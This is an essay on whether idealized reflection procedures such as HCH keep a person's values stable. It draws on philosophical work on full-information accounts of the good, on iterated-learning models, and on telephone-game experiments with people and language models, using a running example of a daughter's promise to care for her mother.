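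### Whether complete information would remove the effect

Perhaps order matters only because real people stop reflecting before they know everything relevant. A full-information account defines a person's good as, roughly, whatever she would choose for her own sake if she fully understood her circumstances and every life she could lead. Loeb (1995) describes one version, in which rational desires are those that would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". He notes that such theories have persisted despite many clever counterexamples, partly because they are so intuitively appealing.

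Full information specifies what Ruth knows at the end but not how she came to know it. Two Ruths could both eventually learn every relevant fact, one starting with the lives of carers and the other with the lives of people in care homes. If both follow the half-weight rule, they will want different things despite knowing the same facts. A defender could object that the half-weight rule is irrational, since it treats equally good arguments unequally. This seems right, but the defender then has to say how much weight each argument deserves, which will be difficult without some standard beyond what an informed Ruth would want.

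Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether anyone could survey all her possible lives from a "birds-eye point of view" and also know what each would be like from the inside. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, fully appreciating a life may require being a certain sort of person. Someone sensitive enough to appreciate a life of close attention to other people, for example, may be unable to appreciate a life of cheerful obliviousness. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

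Rosati's argument concerns whether such an advisor is possible, but it also suggests a reason why order would matter. If learning what a life is like changes the learner, she meets the next life as a different person. A Ruth who has just lived through ten years of devoted care may find a freer life shallow, while a Ruth who lived the freer life first may find devoted care suffocating. If the changes stay with her, the order of the lives can affect her verdict. If they don't, it is unclear whose verdict it is. (Some philosophers try to escape this by having her forget each life before she begins the next.)

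Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove that the advisor is impossible, and that her arguments apply only to theories in which the person knows everything. A theory could instead be based on what Ruth would want if she knew all she is capable of knowing. This advisor is easier to imagine, and Ruth would have to change less to become her. But the trolley experiments suggest that an ordinary person's views can depend on order too.

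In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends full-information accounts against another of Rosati's objections, that they tie a person to her current motives and so cannot guide her on what kind of person to be. He argues that a person's ideals can count among her motives. This might also help with the problem of order. If Ruth wants to be someone whose views don't depend on which memoir she picked up first, she has a reason of her own to distrust any conclusion that does, though her ideal wouldn't determine which conclusion to adopt instead.

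### Which way of improving a person should count

Many philosophers accept idealizing subjectivism, the view that what a person should value depends on what an improved version of her would value. The improved version might be not only better informed but also calmer, more imaginative or more consistent. Different improvements may lead to different values, so the view needs some way to choose between them.

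This view can't select an improvement by checking whether it leads to the correct values, because it defines the correct values as the ones the improvement leads to. Nor can it always rely on the difference between being persuaded and manipulated. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but most people who read it lose interest in helping strangers. Ruth would probably lose interest too, and would then say that the book had opened her eyes. An ideally informed Ruth would have very different values depending on whether she had read the book, and the facts don't settle whether she should have read it.

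Someone choosing a procedure for reflecting on her values could use whichever one she currently favours, but she may be torn between several, and her current preferences about procedures may be mistaken. She could instead use the procedure that her improved self would favour, but she needs a way to improve herself before she can find out which one that is. This is like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by using the best voting rule. Her approval of a procedure after using it is also weak evidence that the procedure is good, because even brainwashing could leave its victim grateful for it.

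One reply is that the different procedures might agree in the end. Another is that they don't have to agree about everything. If almost every plausible improved Ruth would refuse to leave her mother without any care, today's Ruth can rely on that, even if the improved Ruths disagree about care homes. She might also proceed in small steps, letting a slightly wiser version of herself choose the next improvement. This avoids jumping to a mind she couldn't understand, but each step can still affect which later steps look wise.

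HCH is unusually precise among these procedures, but someone still has to choose the baseline and the lifetime, and different choices may give different answers. If Ruth asked HCH whether it is a good way to work out her values and it answered yes, she would learn very little, since a badly designed procedure could give the same answer.

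## Forgetting as a device in philosophical accounts of ideal judgment

Philosophers considered wiping a judge's memory more than twenty years before Christiano described HCH, because someone who learns from the inside what one life is like may no longer judge the next one fairly.

The idea comes from the debate about full-information accounts of a person's good, which Rosati also calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Some versions base a person's good on what her informed self would advise her actual self to pursue, not on what her informed self would want for herself, because the two have different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013, with Williamson writing as crazy88) give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her informed self already knows the time and has no wish to look it up, but would still advise her to.

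### Living each life and forgetting it

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could become this well informed. He first claims that we can't judge some lives from a description. Ruth can read that nursing a dying parent is lonely and sometimes joyful, but on this view she won't know how good that life is until she has lived it. Her ideal judge would therefore have to live every life open to Ruth.

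Sobel next claims that living one life can spoil the judgment of another. His later paper *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of first kisses. After several, the judge can't experience another as she would have if she had never kissed anyone. Or suppose she nurses Ruth's mother until she dies in one life and moves her to a care home in the next. If she remembers the first life, the diagnosis doesn't shock her in the second, and she knows how the illness will go. She finds out what the care home is like for a woman who has already watched her mother die, which is not a life Ruth could have.

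In the amnesia model, which Sobel presents as the most plausible way to meet both demands, the judge lives one life, loses all memory of it, and lives the next as if it were her only one. After the last life, she regains all the memories and compares the lives.

People use milder resets all the time. Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order, all without any opinion about which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel uses this example against the philosopher David Enoch, who argues that it makes sense to improve a procedure only if it tracks some independent truth. If the time depended on what a watch showed, nobody would have reason to charge its battery for the sake of accuracy. Sobel replies that the test does track an independent truth, which is what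 each option would be like for the person, and that the clean palate helps her get it right.

### What happens when the memories return

Sobel's first objection to the amnesia model is that the judge may be unable to evaluate the lives she remembers properly. A taster stays much the same person from one spoonful to the next, but living a life can change almost everything about a person. The judge lived each life with that life's outlook, and now remembers them all with a single outlook shaped by all of them. Suddenly recalling a life in this way may be very different from living it.

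Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Ruth who nurses her mother rates her life 9 out of 10 on her last day, while the Ruth who chose the care home and went back to work rates hers 8. Then the judge regains her memories of both lives and of a thousand others, many of them adventurous. She remembers the years of nursing perfectly, but they now seem cramped to her, so she gives that life 5 and the other 7, reversing the ranking.

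She could rely on the original scores instead, but they may not measure the same thing, because she gave the 9 when she had learned to value care above most things and the 8 when she hadn't. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that one person's scores from different times are hard to compare for the same reason that scores from different people are.

Sobel's other objection to the model is that the process might drive the judge mad. Requiring her to be sane might leave no suitable judge, because perhaps anyone similar enough to Ruth to set the standard for Ruth's good would go mad. This objection seems weaker than the one about recall because it depends on a guess about a kind of mind that nobody has observed.

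Defenders of ideal comparison have replied by giving the judge an easier task. She could relive any two lives as often as she liked, with fresh amnesia each time, and say only which felt better. Her own outlook would then matter less, and small errors of memory might cancel out. This is a reasonable way to judge how pleasant a life is, but Ruth wants to know whether her promise binds her, and the more pleasant life could be the one in which she wrongly broke it.

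A more general worry lies behind both objections. Sobel, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, says that the limits which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Ruth's promise matters to her partly because she has one mother and one life in which to keep it. A judge who has had a thousand lives may no longer understand why that is important. Sobel concluded in 1994 that the full-information approach was unworkable, though in 2009 he still thought that accounts based on informed desires were the most plausible available.

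### A parliament and a set of clones

Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also defeat Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. They suggest replacing the single judge with a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate many versions of Ruth, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then vote on what Ruth should do and trade with one another. If most members want Ruth's mother at home and a minority care intensely about Ruth's health, they might agree on home care with a paid nurse three nights a week.

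No member of the parliament has to forget anything, so neither objection to the amnesia model applies. Sobel also objects that Ruth's informed self would keep changing, leaving many informed Ruths with conflicting advice and no obvious way to choose between them. The parliament helps with this too, because its members vote and trade to reach a single answer.

A parliament can remove an order effect even when all its members are subject to it. Under the half-weight rule, Ruth favoured home in seven of the ten possible orders of three arguments for home and two for the care home. A parliament with one member for each order therefore votes seven to three for home, the side with more arguments. If the members are instead picked at random from a large population with the same split, a parliament of three votes for the care home about 22 percent of the time, and a parliament of eleven about 8 percent.

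But someone has to choose the parliament's members. Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that if most of the lives a person could live would drive her insane, choosing members at random might produce "a vote by the mad". They also worry that accurate simulations might be moral agents to whom we would have obligations.

Muehlhauser and Williamson concede a further problem. If some lives can't be judged without being lived, no member has the experience needed to compare her own life with all the others. A member who spent ten years nursing her mother may overrate devotion because she has never known anything else. They think this could be fatal to a theory of what a person's good is. It may be tolerable in a method that an AI uses to estimate what is good for that person, since an estimate can be useful without being perfect.

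Sobel also fears that the ideal judge, having known much better lives, might judge the real person so limited that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament doesn't clearly solve this.

A commenter on their article proposed replacing amnesia with clones who live the different lives at the same time. Nothing could then carry over from one life to the next, including physical changes that a memory wipe would leave behind. The commenter saw that this doesn't help with the final step, because whoever gives advice after taking in all the lives may still use standards that the original person would reject. The commenter therefore suggested setting the standards in advance. For example, Ruth might choose a weighted average of long life, happiness and influence on the world, score every simulated life by it, and pick one she likes from the top ten.

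Another commenter replied that anyone who could already write down such a formula would hardly need an ideal advisor. The advisor is also supposed to disagree with the original person sometimes. If Ruth had taken a drug that made drinking bleach seem wonderful, she would want advice from someone whose standards the drug had not affected. This seems right, but it doesn't solve the first commenter's problem, because Ruth still has to distinguish an advisor who has seen more from one who has merely changed.

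### Memories compared with written reports

All of this work is older than HCH, so what follows is an inference from comparing the designs. Copies in HCH are much like the concurrent clones. The main difference is that nobody in HCH ever gets the copies' memories back.

| Procedure | What keeps the lives or inquiries apart | Who makes the final judgment, and from what |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia model | The judge forgets each life before the next | A much changed judge who remembers every life |
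| Parliament | Each version develops along its own path | Members who each know one path and vote |
| HCH | Every copy starts from the baseline | A root copy close to the baseline, who reads short answers |

Sobel's objection about recall therefore doesn't apply. The root copy can't misjudge her memory of a life from a changed outlook, because she has no such memory. She is also unlikely to go mad from a day's reading, and she has no memory of a perfect life that would make her own seem worthless. She still has the ordinary human limits that Sobel thinks our values depend on.

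But she has to judge from reports, and in ordinary HCH these come from copies who haven't lived the lives either. A copy who lives for one day can imagine ten years of nursing and draw on the nursing Ruth did before the baseline, but she can't find out how the ten years would turn out. If Sobel is right that some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, no copy can judge those lives.

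How much poor reports matter depends on what HCH is for. If its answer is an estimate of what Ruth would value with more experience, poor reports make the estimate less accurate, and Ruth can decide whether it is good enough. If its answer is by definition her considered judgment, it can't be inaccurate, so Ruth would need a reason other than accuracy to want better reports.

### What an informed self can convey

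Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives reasons to doubt that the answers in HCH could convey everything the copies had learned, even if each copy lived a whole life before writing hers.

Shemmer starts from the philosopher Peter Railton's version of the advisor account, in which a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her to want. He asks how the person would acquire the new desire. If it simply appeared, unconnected to anything she had known or wanted before, it would cause a sort of psychological rift that no reasonable advisor would normally wish on her. If she first received all of the advisor's knowledge, she would in effect become the advisor, and what is good for the advisor may not be good for her. So the advisor should want her to have only desires that she could reasonably adopt on learning of the advice. She need not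 understand the justification herself, but there must at least be someone she has good reason to trust who could understand it.

Some advice easily passes this test. If a man is about to drink petrol he takes for gin, his advisor can point to evidence about what is in the glass and to the man's wish to stay alive. But suppose the man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his advisor has tried vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks this preference justifies nothing unless the advisor can connect it to something the man already wants. The advisor might claim that a mango gives exactly the delight the man already loves in some other food, but nobody can check whether the two experiences feel the same. The advisor also cannot simply recommend what he himself currently likes, because his tastes may change with further experience, leaving no settled answer about what is good for the man.

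This seems too strict for matters of taste. Sobel remarks that a person would be strange if she refused to ask locals about restaurants because the desires they might give her seemed alien. Shemmer anticipates an appeal to enjoyment, and answers that a theory meant to explain well-being in terms of desire can't assume a constant desire for pleasure without being circular. But HCH isn't a theory of well-being, so Ruth can rely on her ordinary wish to enjoy things and take a copy's word about vanilla. The copies also share every memory up to the baseline. If one writes that an experience felt like a particular evening in her mother's kitchen, the root copy knows which feeling she means. Shemmer could reply that the experience may have altered how the copy compares feelings, and that nobody can check whether it did.

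Shemmer's argument has more force when an experience changes what someone cares about. He imagines a man who hates homosexuals, and whose hatred is more a deep feeling than a belief. The man's informed self gets stuck on an island with a gay man for two weeks, comes to respect gay people, and wants his actual self to change as well. When the actual self hears about this, he can only conclude that his informed self has been bewitched or has lost his mind. On the reading of Railton that Shemmer considers best, the informed self can't reasonably want the change for him, even though most of us think his life would go better with it. Shemmer concludes that we must either give up this account of well-being or revise our intuitions about such cases.

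If this man were the root copy in the generous version of HCH, he would at least know that the report came from someone who had shared his mind at the baseline. That wouldn't be enough, because Shemmer already assumes, for the sake of argument, that the message is genuine, and the difficulty he raises remains. Sending a thousand copies to the island wouldn't help much either. If 990 of them came back changed, the root copy would learn that the island reliably changes people like him, but a drug could also reliably change them.

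If a cult had converted the copy instead, the root copy would dismiss the report in the same way, and this time he would be right to. It might help if the copy on the island reported reasons that don't depend on having been there. He could write that his companion nursed him through a fever, or that something he and the root copy both believed about gay people is false, and other copies could check the second claim. Most real prejudice probably rests partly on beliefs of this kind, so such reports could reduce it somewhat. They would do little to change Shemmer's man, whose hatred doesn't depend mainly on what he believes.

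## How values can shift through the messages copies leave each other

The copy who came back from the island could not put enough of his experience into his report. Text can also carry too much from copy to copy, so a note that many copies revise, as in the earlier chain of 50, can end up far from what any of them would have written alone.

### A million short lives in a row

The definition of HCH allows copies to work in series. Suppose someone asks for Ruth's best thoughts about her promise after a million rounds of reflection. The root copy asks another copy for the best thoughts after 999,999 rounds, spends her day studying and improving the reply, and returns the result. The copy she asked has done the same with the thoughts after 999,998 rounds. The last copy, asked for only one round, thinks for a day and writes down her thoughts. Because the number of rounds falls with every question,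 the definition still gives a single answer. A million copies thinking for a day each add up to about 2,700 years of thought.

Write s(n) for the text after n rounds, and g(s) for the text a copy writes after reading s. If we ignore the number in the question, then

s(n+1) = g(s(n)).

This has much the same form as the rule for a continuing deliberator's values, except that a text changes instead of a mind. The reset keeps g the same in every round, but s(n) can still move far from s(1).

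Limiting depth would help, since the ten-level tree allows only ten rounds. But in some thinking each step depends on the last, so shortening the chain also rules out some discoveries.

People who discuss HCH disagree about how closely such a chain resembles one person thinking for a long time. An ordinary person also resumes her earlier thinking each morning and can get stuck in the same patterns of thought, but she keeps her whole brain, while a copy leaves the next one only a few pages. Defenders of the chain reply that reading those pages does little more than take extra time, and that copies could live longer than a day, or even two weeks, if they need more time to catch up.

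### What each design carries over

Ought describes several ways for short-lived workers to build on one another's work, and they differ in what a later worker inherits.

| Design | What a later copy receives | What can build up |
|---|---|---|
| Basic HCH | Answers to the questions she asked | Changes to an answer on its way up the tree |
| Iteration | The question, the number of calls left, and the last partial answer with its notes | One change to the draft per worker |
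| Strong HCH | A follow-up message, and her memory of the earlier ones | Changes in her mind as well as in the text |
| Persistent workspace | The current version of a page | Any number of revisions to the same page |

Ought writes iteration with three workers as f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))). The innermost worker goes first, with the task x, two calls left and an empty starting text. The million-round chain has the same structure with more workers. Notes help only if one worker can write them and the next can read them in the 15 minutes each has.

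In strong HCH, a copy can ask how big a football field is and then write, "What about a soccer field?" The copy who answers remembers the first question. The design suggests that this weakens the reset, because a copy who receives a thousand follow-up messages is in effect one person who keeps deliberating. But every message also produces a pointer to the copy's new state, and the old pointers still work. If Ruth thinks a copy has gone astray, she can return to that copy's state from ten messages earlier, which nobody can do with a real person. With real workers, Ought would have a different person handle each message, so only the text would carry over.

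In a persistent workspace, a page might start with the answer "I don't know." Workers take turns making one small improvement, or pass if they don't see one. If the answer changes, the system marks every page that relied on it as out of date, and someone revises those too. Workers can therefore correct a mistake even after an answer has been sent, but revision can also continue indefinitely. If each worker finds Ruth's page on filial duty slightly too lenient, the page will keep getting sterner as long as anyone works on it. If edits overwrite the old text, nobody can see that the page used to be milder.

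Some accounts of strong HCH add a shared memory that every copy can read and change. Ought prefers data that nobody can alter in place, because changes to shared data could affect distant copies without passing through the copy who asked the question. A shift in values that spread this way would also be harder to trace.

### Learners who learn from learners

Researchers who study how languages evolve have examined a similar chain, in which children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, and each generation changes it a little. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens to the language over many generations if the learners follow the rules of probability.

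Every learner starts with the same prior, which gives the probability of each possible language before she has heard anything. She hears some sentences, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, known as the posterior. She then produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that after enough learners, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

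To see why, suppose that one learner speaks language h with exactly its prior probability, P(h). She produces data d with probability P(d|h), so the next learner hears d with overall probability P(d), the average over all the languages. That learner picks h with probability P(h|d). Adding up over all possible data, her chance of speaking h is

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h),

because the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. So once the learners' languages follow the prior, they continue to follow it. A standard theorem shows that the chain also approaches the prior from any other start, provided that learners can eventually get from any language to any other and don't go round in a fixed cycle. Less formally, the first learner's data is one piece of information, while the prior affects every learner in the chain.

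Suppose the copies of Ruth want to know what share, p, of people like her mother settle well in a good care home. At the baseline, her beliefs about p follow the distribution Beta(3,7), as if she remembered ten people, three of whom settled well, so her estimate is 0.30. One copy then becomes convinced by excellent evidence that p is 0.9. She writes ten typical stories for the next copy, of which nine on average end well, but doesn't pass on the evidence. The next copy combines these stories with the ten people she remembers and gets (3 + 9)/20 = 0.60. She picks a value from her updated beliefs and writes ten stories of her own. If one copy holds the value p, the expected value for the next is (3 + 10p)/20, so the expected value moves halfway back to 0.30 with each copy.

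| Stories each copy writes | After 1 copy | After 2 | After 3 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 990 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.882 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

Longer messages slow the loss but don't stop it. These figures are averages over many chains, while a single chain keeps wandering and is typically about 0.14 away from 0.30.

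A chain like this doesn't move Ruth's views steadily further from the baseline, but it also doesn't keep anything she learns. After 2,700 years of thought, it returns an opinion she could have given in the first minute. The prior also isn't quite the same as her values. Griffiths and Kalish explain that it covers everything that makes a hypothesis easy to adopt, including the limits of working memory. A chain of copies thinking about morality might therefore end with whichever principle is easiest to pick up from a page of notes, even if Ruth never much believed it.

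### Where the copies differ from these learners

Griffiths and Kalish were writing about language, and applying their theorem to HCH is an inference that depends on some doubtful assumptions. One is that learners pick a view at random according to its probability. Griffiths and Kalish also consider learners who always adopt the most probable view, and find that the outcome then depends on how much information each learner passes on as well as on the prior. Suppose each copy adopts the most probable view, starts out 70 percent confident that the promise binds, and reads one note, which has a 35 percent chance of pointing the wrong way. Even a note against the promise leaves her 56 percent confident that it binds, so every copy says that it does.

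The copies can also do better than the learners in the model. A copy can write, "My estimate is 0.9, from 500 cases, and I have already allowed for our hunch." The next copy then knows not to count the hunch again. She can look up the original cases if someone has stored them behind a pointer, and she can check an argument for herself instead of guessing from examples what the writer believed. So the theorem probably applies best to what the copies don't spell out, such as their tone or their choice of examples.

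All this requires the reader to recognise the writer as a copy of herself. AI models don't always do this. A participant in the forum discussion *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports that when people connect two instances of Claude without explaining the situation, the smaller models often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude. A copy of Ruth would know about the arrangement if the baseline included an explanation of it.

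New observations would also help correct the copies. In later models where the world affects what learners say, the languages they end up with reflect the world as well as the prior. But copies in basic HCH have only their memories and one another's answers, so they get no new observations.

A weaker result from the same mathematics holds however the copies reason, as long as each new draft depends only on the last one. Suppose each copy writes either that the promise binds or that it doesn't, and that copies reverse "it binds" 1 percent of the time and "it doesn't bind" 2 percent of the time. In the long run, they write that it binds two-thirds of the time. After 100 rounds, only about 5 percent of the first draft's influence is left. The chain works as intended if copies reverse the wrong view more often because they can see what is wrong with it, but the result would be the same if they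 just found one view more comfortable to write down.

### Chains of people and chains of language models

*Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment with people that tested the prediction about priors. Participants learned how one quantity depends on another, and each person's answers became the next person's examples. As predicted, the chains moved towards the relationships that people find natural.

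In other experiments, a text or an object passes along a line of people, as in the game of telephone. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews two decades of these experiments. In one, participants resized a picture of a hand axe to match the previous person's version as closely as they could. The sizes spread out over time, as expected if people overlook differences of about 3.43 percent. When people made clay figurines instead, experts were off by about 8 percent and non-experts by about 15 percent.

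Averaging many chains removes most random errors like these. It helps less with stories, because they change in the same direction in every chain. People are more likely to pass on negative information than positive, social information than other kinds, and details that fit a stereotype than details that don't. If copies of Ruth summarised one another's notes on care homes, a single account of neglect might outlast fifty accounts of pleasant afternoons. Derex and colleagues add that many of these biases also appear when language models summarise the same material.

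In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran such chains with six language models. Each instance of a model received a text and passed its output to a fresh instance of the same model, for 50 steps. The instances shared no memory, which makes this one of the closest experiments to a chain of copies in HCH. Each chain had one of three tasks, which were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. The researchers used 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, or 1,800 chains in all.

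To measure where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line,

final value = I + s × initial value,

to properties such as how positive or how toxic (rude or disrespectful) a text was. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s, so at full strength the starting text makes no difference. The care home example has the same form, with I = 0.15 and s = 0.5 for each copy, and its attractor is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30.

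The researchers found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is less impressive for toxicity and positivity, because a chain has little room to move away from its starting point on a scale with fixed ends. The differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing the weakest, so the starting text's influence fades faster when the instructions leave more freedom. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. For the two Llama models, the final positivity scores had two peaks, and a single straight line can't show which texts end up at which peak.

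The effect of one step often predicted little about the effect of many. In one task, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but much more toxic after nine steps. Texts were about as difficult to read after one step as before, but their difficulty changed dramatically over many steps. So someone who found that one copy of Ruth barely altered the notes she received would know little about how the notes would change over a thousand copies.

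The study measured features of style rather than moral conclusions, so it doesn't show that values would shift in the same way. But "improve these thoughts about my promise" allows much more change than "rephrase this," so shared habits would probably affect the result more.

Repetition can also add patterns that nobody put there. *Searching for Structure* (2024) had language models communicate in an artificial language whose words were random at first. The words slowly became more regular as the models used them, and the researchers then added generations of learners who each saw only part of the vocabulary. In one of the languages, nearly every word for a single object ends in "su", every word for two objects in "pepi", and every word for three in "pitite". Moral notes might likewise become more regular as copies revise them, and a later reader could mistake that regularity for a discovery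 about morality.

### Selection among well-meant messages

In the cases so far, each copy passes on a version of everything she read. In a wide tree, she reads several answers and has to choose what to keep. Critics of HCH argue that these choices select for persuasive messages even if every copy means well.

Suppose a copy of Ruth at the bottom of the tree is asked to compare the costs of two care homes. She has a sudden insight and instead writes, "The person at the top urgently needs to know this," followed by a gripping argument that a daughter who breaks a promise can never be trusted again. The copy who reads it might think it too important to leave out, and so might the next. The arguments that reach the top are therefore the ones copies of Ruth find hardest to leave out, even though none of them went looking for a persuasive argument.

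How serious this is depends on how often readers pass such messages on. The bottom of the ten-level tree has a billion copies. If one in a million writes an urgent message, there are 1,000 of them, and each has to get past eight readers to reach the root copy. If every reader passes on 10 percent of the messages, the root copy will almost certainly never see one. At 50 percent, about four reach her. At 90 percent, about 430 would, but that is far more than the ten answers she reads could hold, so only some could get through. Differences between messages also compound at each level, so a message that readers pass on twice as often as another reaches the top 256 times as often.

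Defenders reply that human organisations fail largely because their members want different things, while copies of Ruth all want the same thing. The critics answer that selection among messages doesn't require selfishness. People tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and a claim is more likely to be passed on without its counter-evidence.

The number of copies is also unlimited in theory, so 99 percent of them could work on checking messages and teaching other copies to reason well. But the copies would have to design those checks themselves, and the critics think this may be as hard as the original problem. One critic admits that his own copies would probably watch out for seductive arguments, but he distrusts this thought because most people would say the same of their copies, and most of them would probably be wrong.

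Another suggestion is to replace the single human with a small group, so that others could challenge an argument that only Ruth finds irresistible. This seems useful, but the output would then be the group's considered judgment rather than Ruth's. Both sides would be more hopeful if the copies could run experiments, though these may help least with moral questions. Ruth could learn from a trial week whether her mother enjoys a care home, but she couldn't learn from any experiment how much she owes her mother.

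The copies could agree to ignore anything that doesn't answer the question they asked. This would stop the most blatant messages, but a copy who reads ten relevant answers and writes one paragraph still has to choose what to include, and she will tend to choose what strikes her. Nobody has measured how much this would distort the output of a real tree, and the calculation above shows that it could be almost nothing or a great deal.

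### Answers that confirm themselves

A bad answer can also persist without a text that makes every reader repeat it. Suppose that whenever a copy asks whether the promise binds, the reply is, "Yes, though the reasons won't fit on a page." She trusts the reply because it comes from herself, and when another copy asks her, she says the same. Nobody has ever seen the reasons, and the answers would be just as consistent with one another if every copy said no instead.

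Christiano's reply about the brainwashing text, that someone has to rule such answers out, also applies here. Making each question smaller than the last, as in the million-round chain, removes the circularity.

But a long chain can still drift towards an attractor, a text that later copies keep reproducing. Such a text lasts only if the copies repair small changes to it. A page that brainwashes its readers is unlikely to last, because one altered line might stop it working. Suppose that copies of Ruth feel guilty when a draft lets her off lightly, and add a paragraph about duty. When a draft seems harsh, they soften it. Every draft then moves towards the same moderately guilty tone, and if someone deletes a paragraph, the next few copies will put something like it back. Some people who have thought about HCH therefore expect its strongest attractors to look like an exaggerated version of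 ordinary human nature. An attractor may also be harder to escape in HCH than in a society, where someone without Ruth's guilt would eventually read the draft.

AI systems that approximate HCH could have the opposite problem and never settle. Suppose developers train each version of a model to imitate a human who consults the previous version, always distrusts its reply, and gives the opposite answer. The versions' answers will then alternate between yes and no forever. Training each version on a mixture of several earlier ones might reduce this alternation, though the answer to a particular question could still vary.

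The designers of a chain could test for some of these problems by starting it from drafts that disagree, much as Perez and colleagues started their chains from 20 different texts. If a stern first draft and a lenient one led to different conclusions after a thousand rounds, the process would be path dependent even though every copy had started from the same baseline. If they led to the same conclusion, the choice of first draft would no longer affect the result, but Ruth still couldn't tell whether the drafts had converged because of good reasons or because of the guilt that all her copies share.

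## How the division of a question affects the answer

Suppose the designers of HCH could stop the notes from drifting and keep every copy's values exactly at the baseline for her whole lifetime. The copies would still have to decide how to divide each question, and different divisions can lead to different answers.

In arithmetic, the way a question is divided doesn't affect the answer. In Ought's example of a tree, a worker who has to find 351 × 5,019 asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, adds one more 5,019, and gets 1,761,669. Another worker could add 351 × 5,000 and 351 × 19 and get the same number. A person's opinions are rarely so consistent. Her answers to the parts of a question may imply something that she would deny if asked about it directly.

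### Three linked questions about the promise

Let P be the claim that Ruth's promise still binds her, and Q the claim that her mother should stay at home. Either can be true without the other. The promise might still bind Ruth but require only that she protect her mother's daily company, which a good care home could provide. Or the promise might no longer bind her, even though home is still the better place for her mother. At the baseline, Ruth has these credences (degrees of belief) in the four combinations.

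| | Her mother should stay at home (Q) | She need not stay at home (not Q) |
|---|---|---|
| The promise binds (P) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| The promise doesn't bind (not P) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Her credence that the promise binds is therefore 0.70, and her credence that her mother should stay at home is 0.45. The claim "if P then Q" is false only when the promise binds and her mother need not stay, so its credence is also 0.70. (If a copy takes the "if" to ask how likely Q is supposing that P is true, she gets 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57, which is still above half.)

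Suppose each copy answers one question, saying yes if her credence is above 0.5 and no if it is below. But if answers already accepted in the tree imply an answer to her question, she must give that answer, whatever her credence.

If the root copy first asks whether P is true and then whether Q is true if P is, both answers are yes. These answers imply Q, so the tree must conclude that Ruth's mother should stay at home, although every copy of Ruth thinks this is probably false. If the root copy instead asks about Q first and then P, the answers are no and yes. The tree must then reject "if P then Q", although every copy thinks that claim is probably true. The three questions can be asked in six orders, with three possible results.

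| Question asked last | P | If P then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Yes | Yes | Yes, overruling the copies |
| If P then Q | Yes | No, overruling the copies | No |
| P | No, overruling the copies | Yes | No |

The result depends on which question comes last, even though nobody's values or beliefs have changed at any point. The reset works perfectly, and every copy would give the same answer to the same question if she considered it alone.

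The root copy could avoid the problem of order by asking a single copy which of the four combinations is most likely. That copy would answer that the promise binds and her mother should stay at home, which has a probability of 0.40. But if she asked a copy only whether her mother should stay at home, it would answer no. So the choice of question can decide the outcome even when she asks only one.

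### Judges who disagree and copies who agree

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) studies this kind of procedure in general. An agent considers several linked claims one at a time. Her initial disposition on each claim is the verdict she would give if she considered it in isolation, which is also what a reset copy provides. She follows that disposition unless it conflicts with what she has already accepted, in which case she follows her earlier decisions.

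In one of List's examples, a man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives after school, and that this freedom would rule out compulsory national service. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime and is justifiable if it does. If he considers freedom first, he concludes that national service is wrong. If he considers crime first, he concludes that it is justifiable, and he must later deny that young people should be free to plan their own lives.

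List proves that the agent can reach opposite conclusions if and only if the claims she is disposed to accept can't all be true together. If some of those claims imply a conclusion and others imply its opposite, she reaches the conclusion by starting with the first set and its opposite by starting with the second. If all the claims can be true together, no earlier decision forces her to accept the opposite of something she is disposed to accept.

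He also shows that the procedure never ends in a contradiction, because it rejects whatever conflicts with earlier decisions. This makes the problem harder to notice in HCH. Someone who read only the tree's final answer and the reasons for it would find a consistent argument, whichever order the root copy used.

Instead of giving priority to earlier answers, the root copy could accept each new answer and revise an earlier one to fit, a possibility List mentions but doesn't develop. In Ruth's case, she would then keep the last answer and give up one of the others. In a large tree, earlier answers might still tend to stand, because reopening one means sending more questions to copies who have already finished, and much other work may depend on that answer. List gives the cost of reversing a decision as one reason real institutions let old decisions stand.

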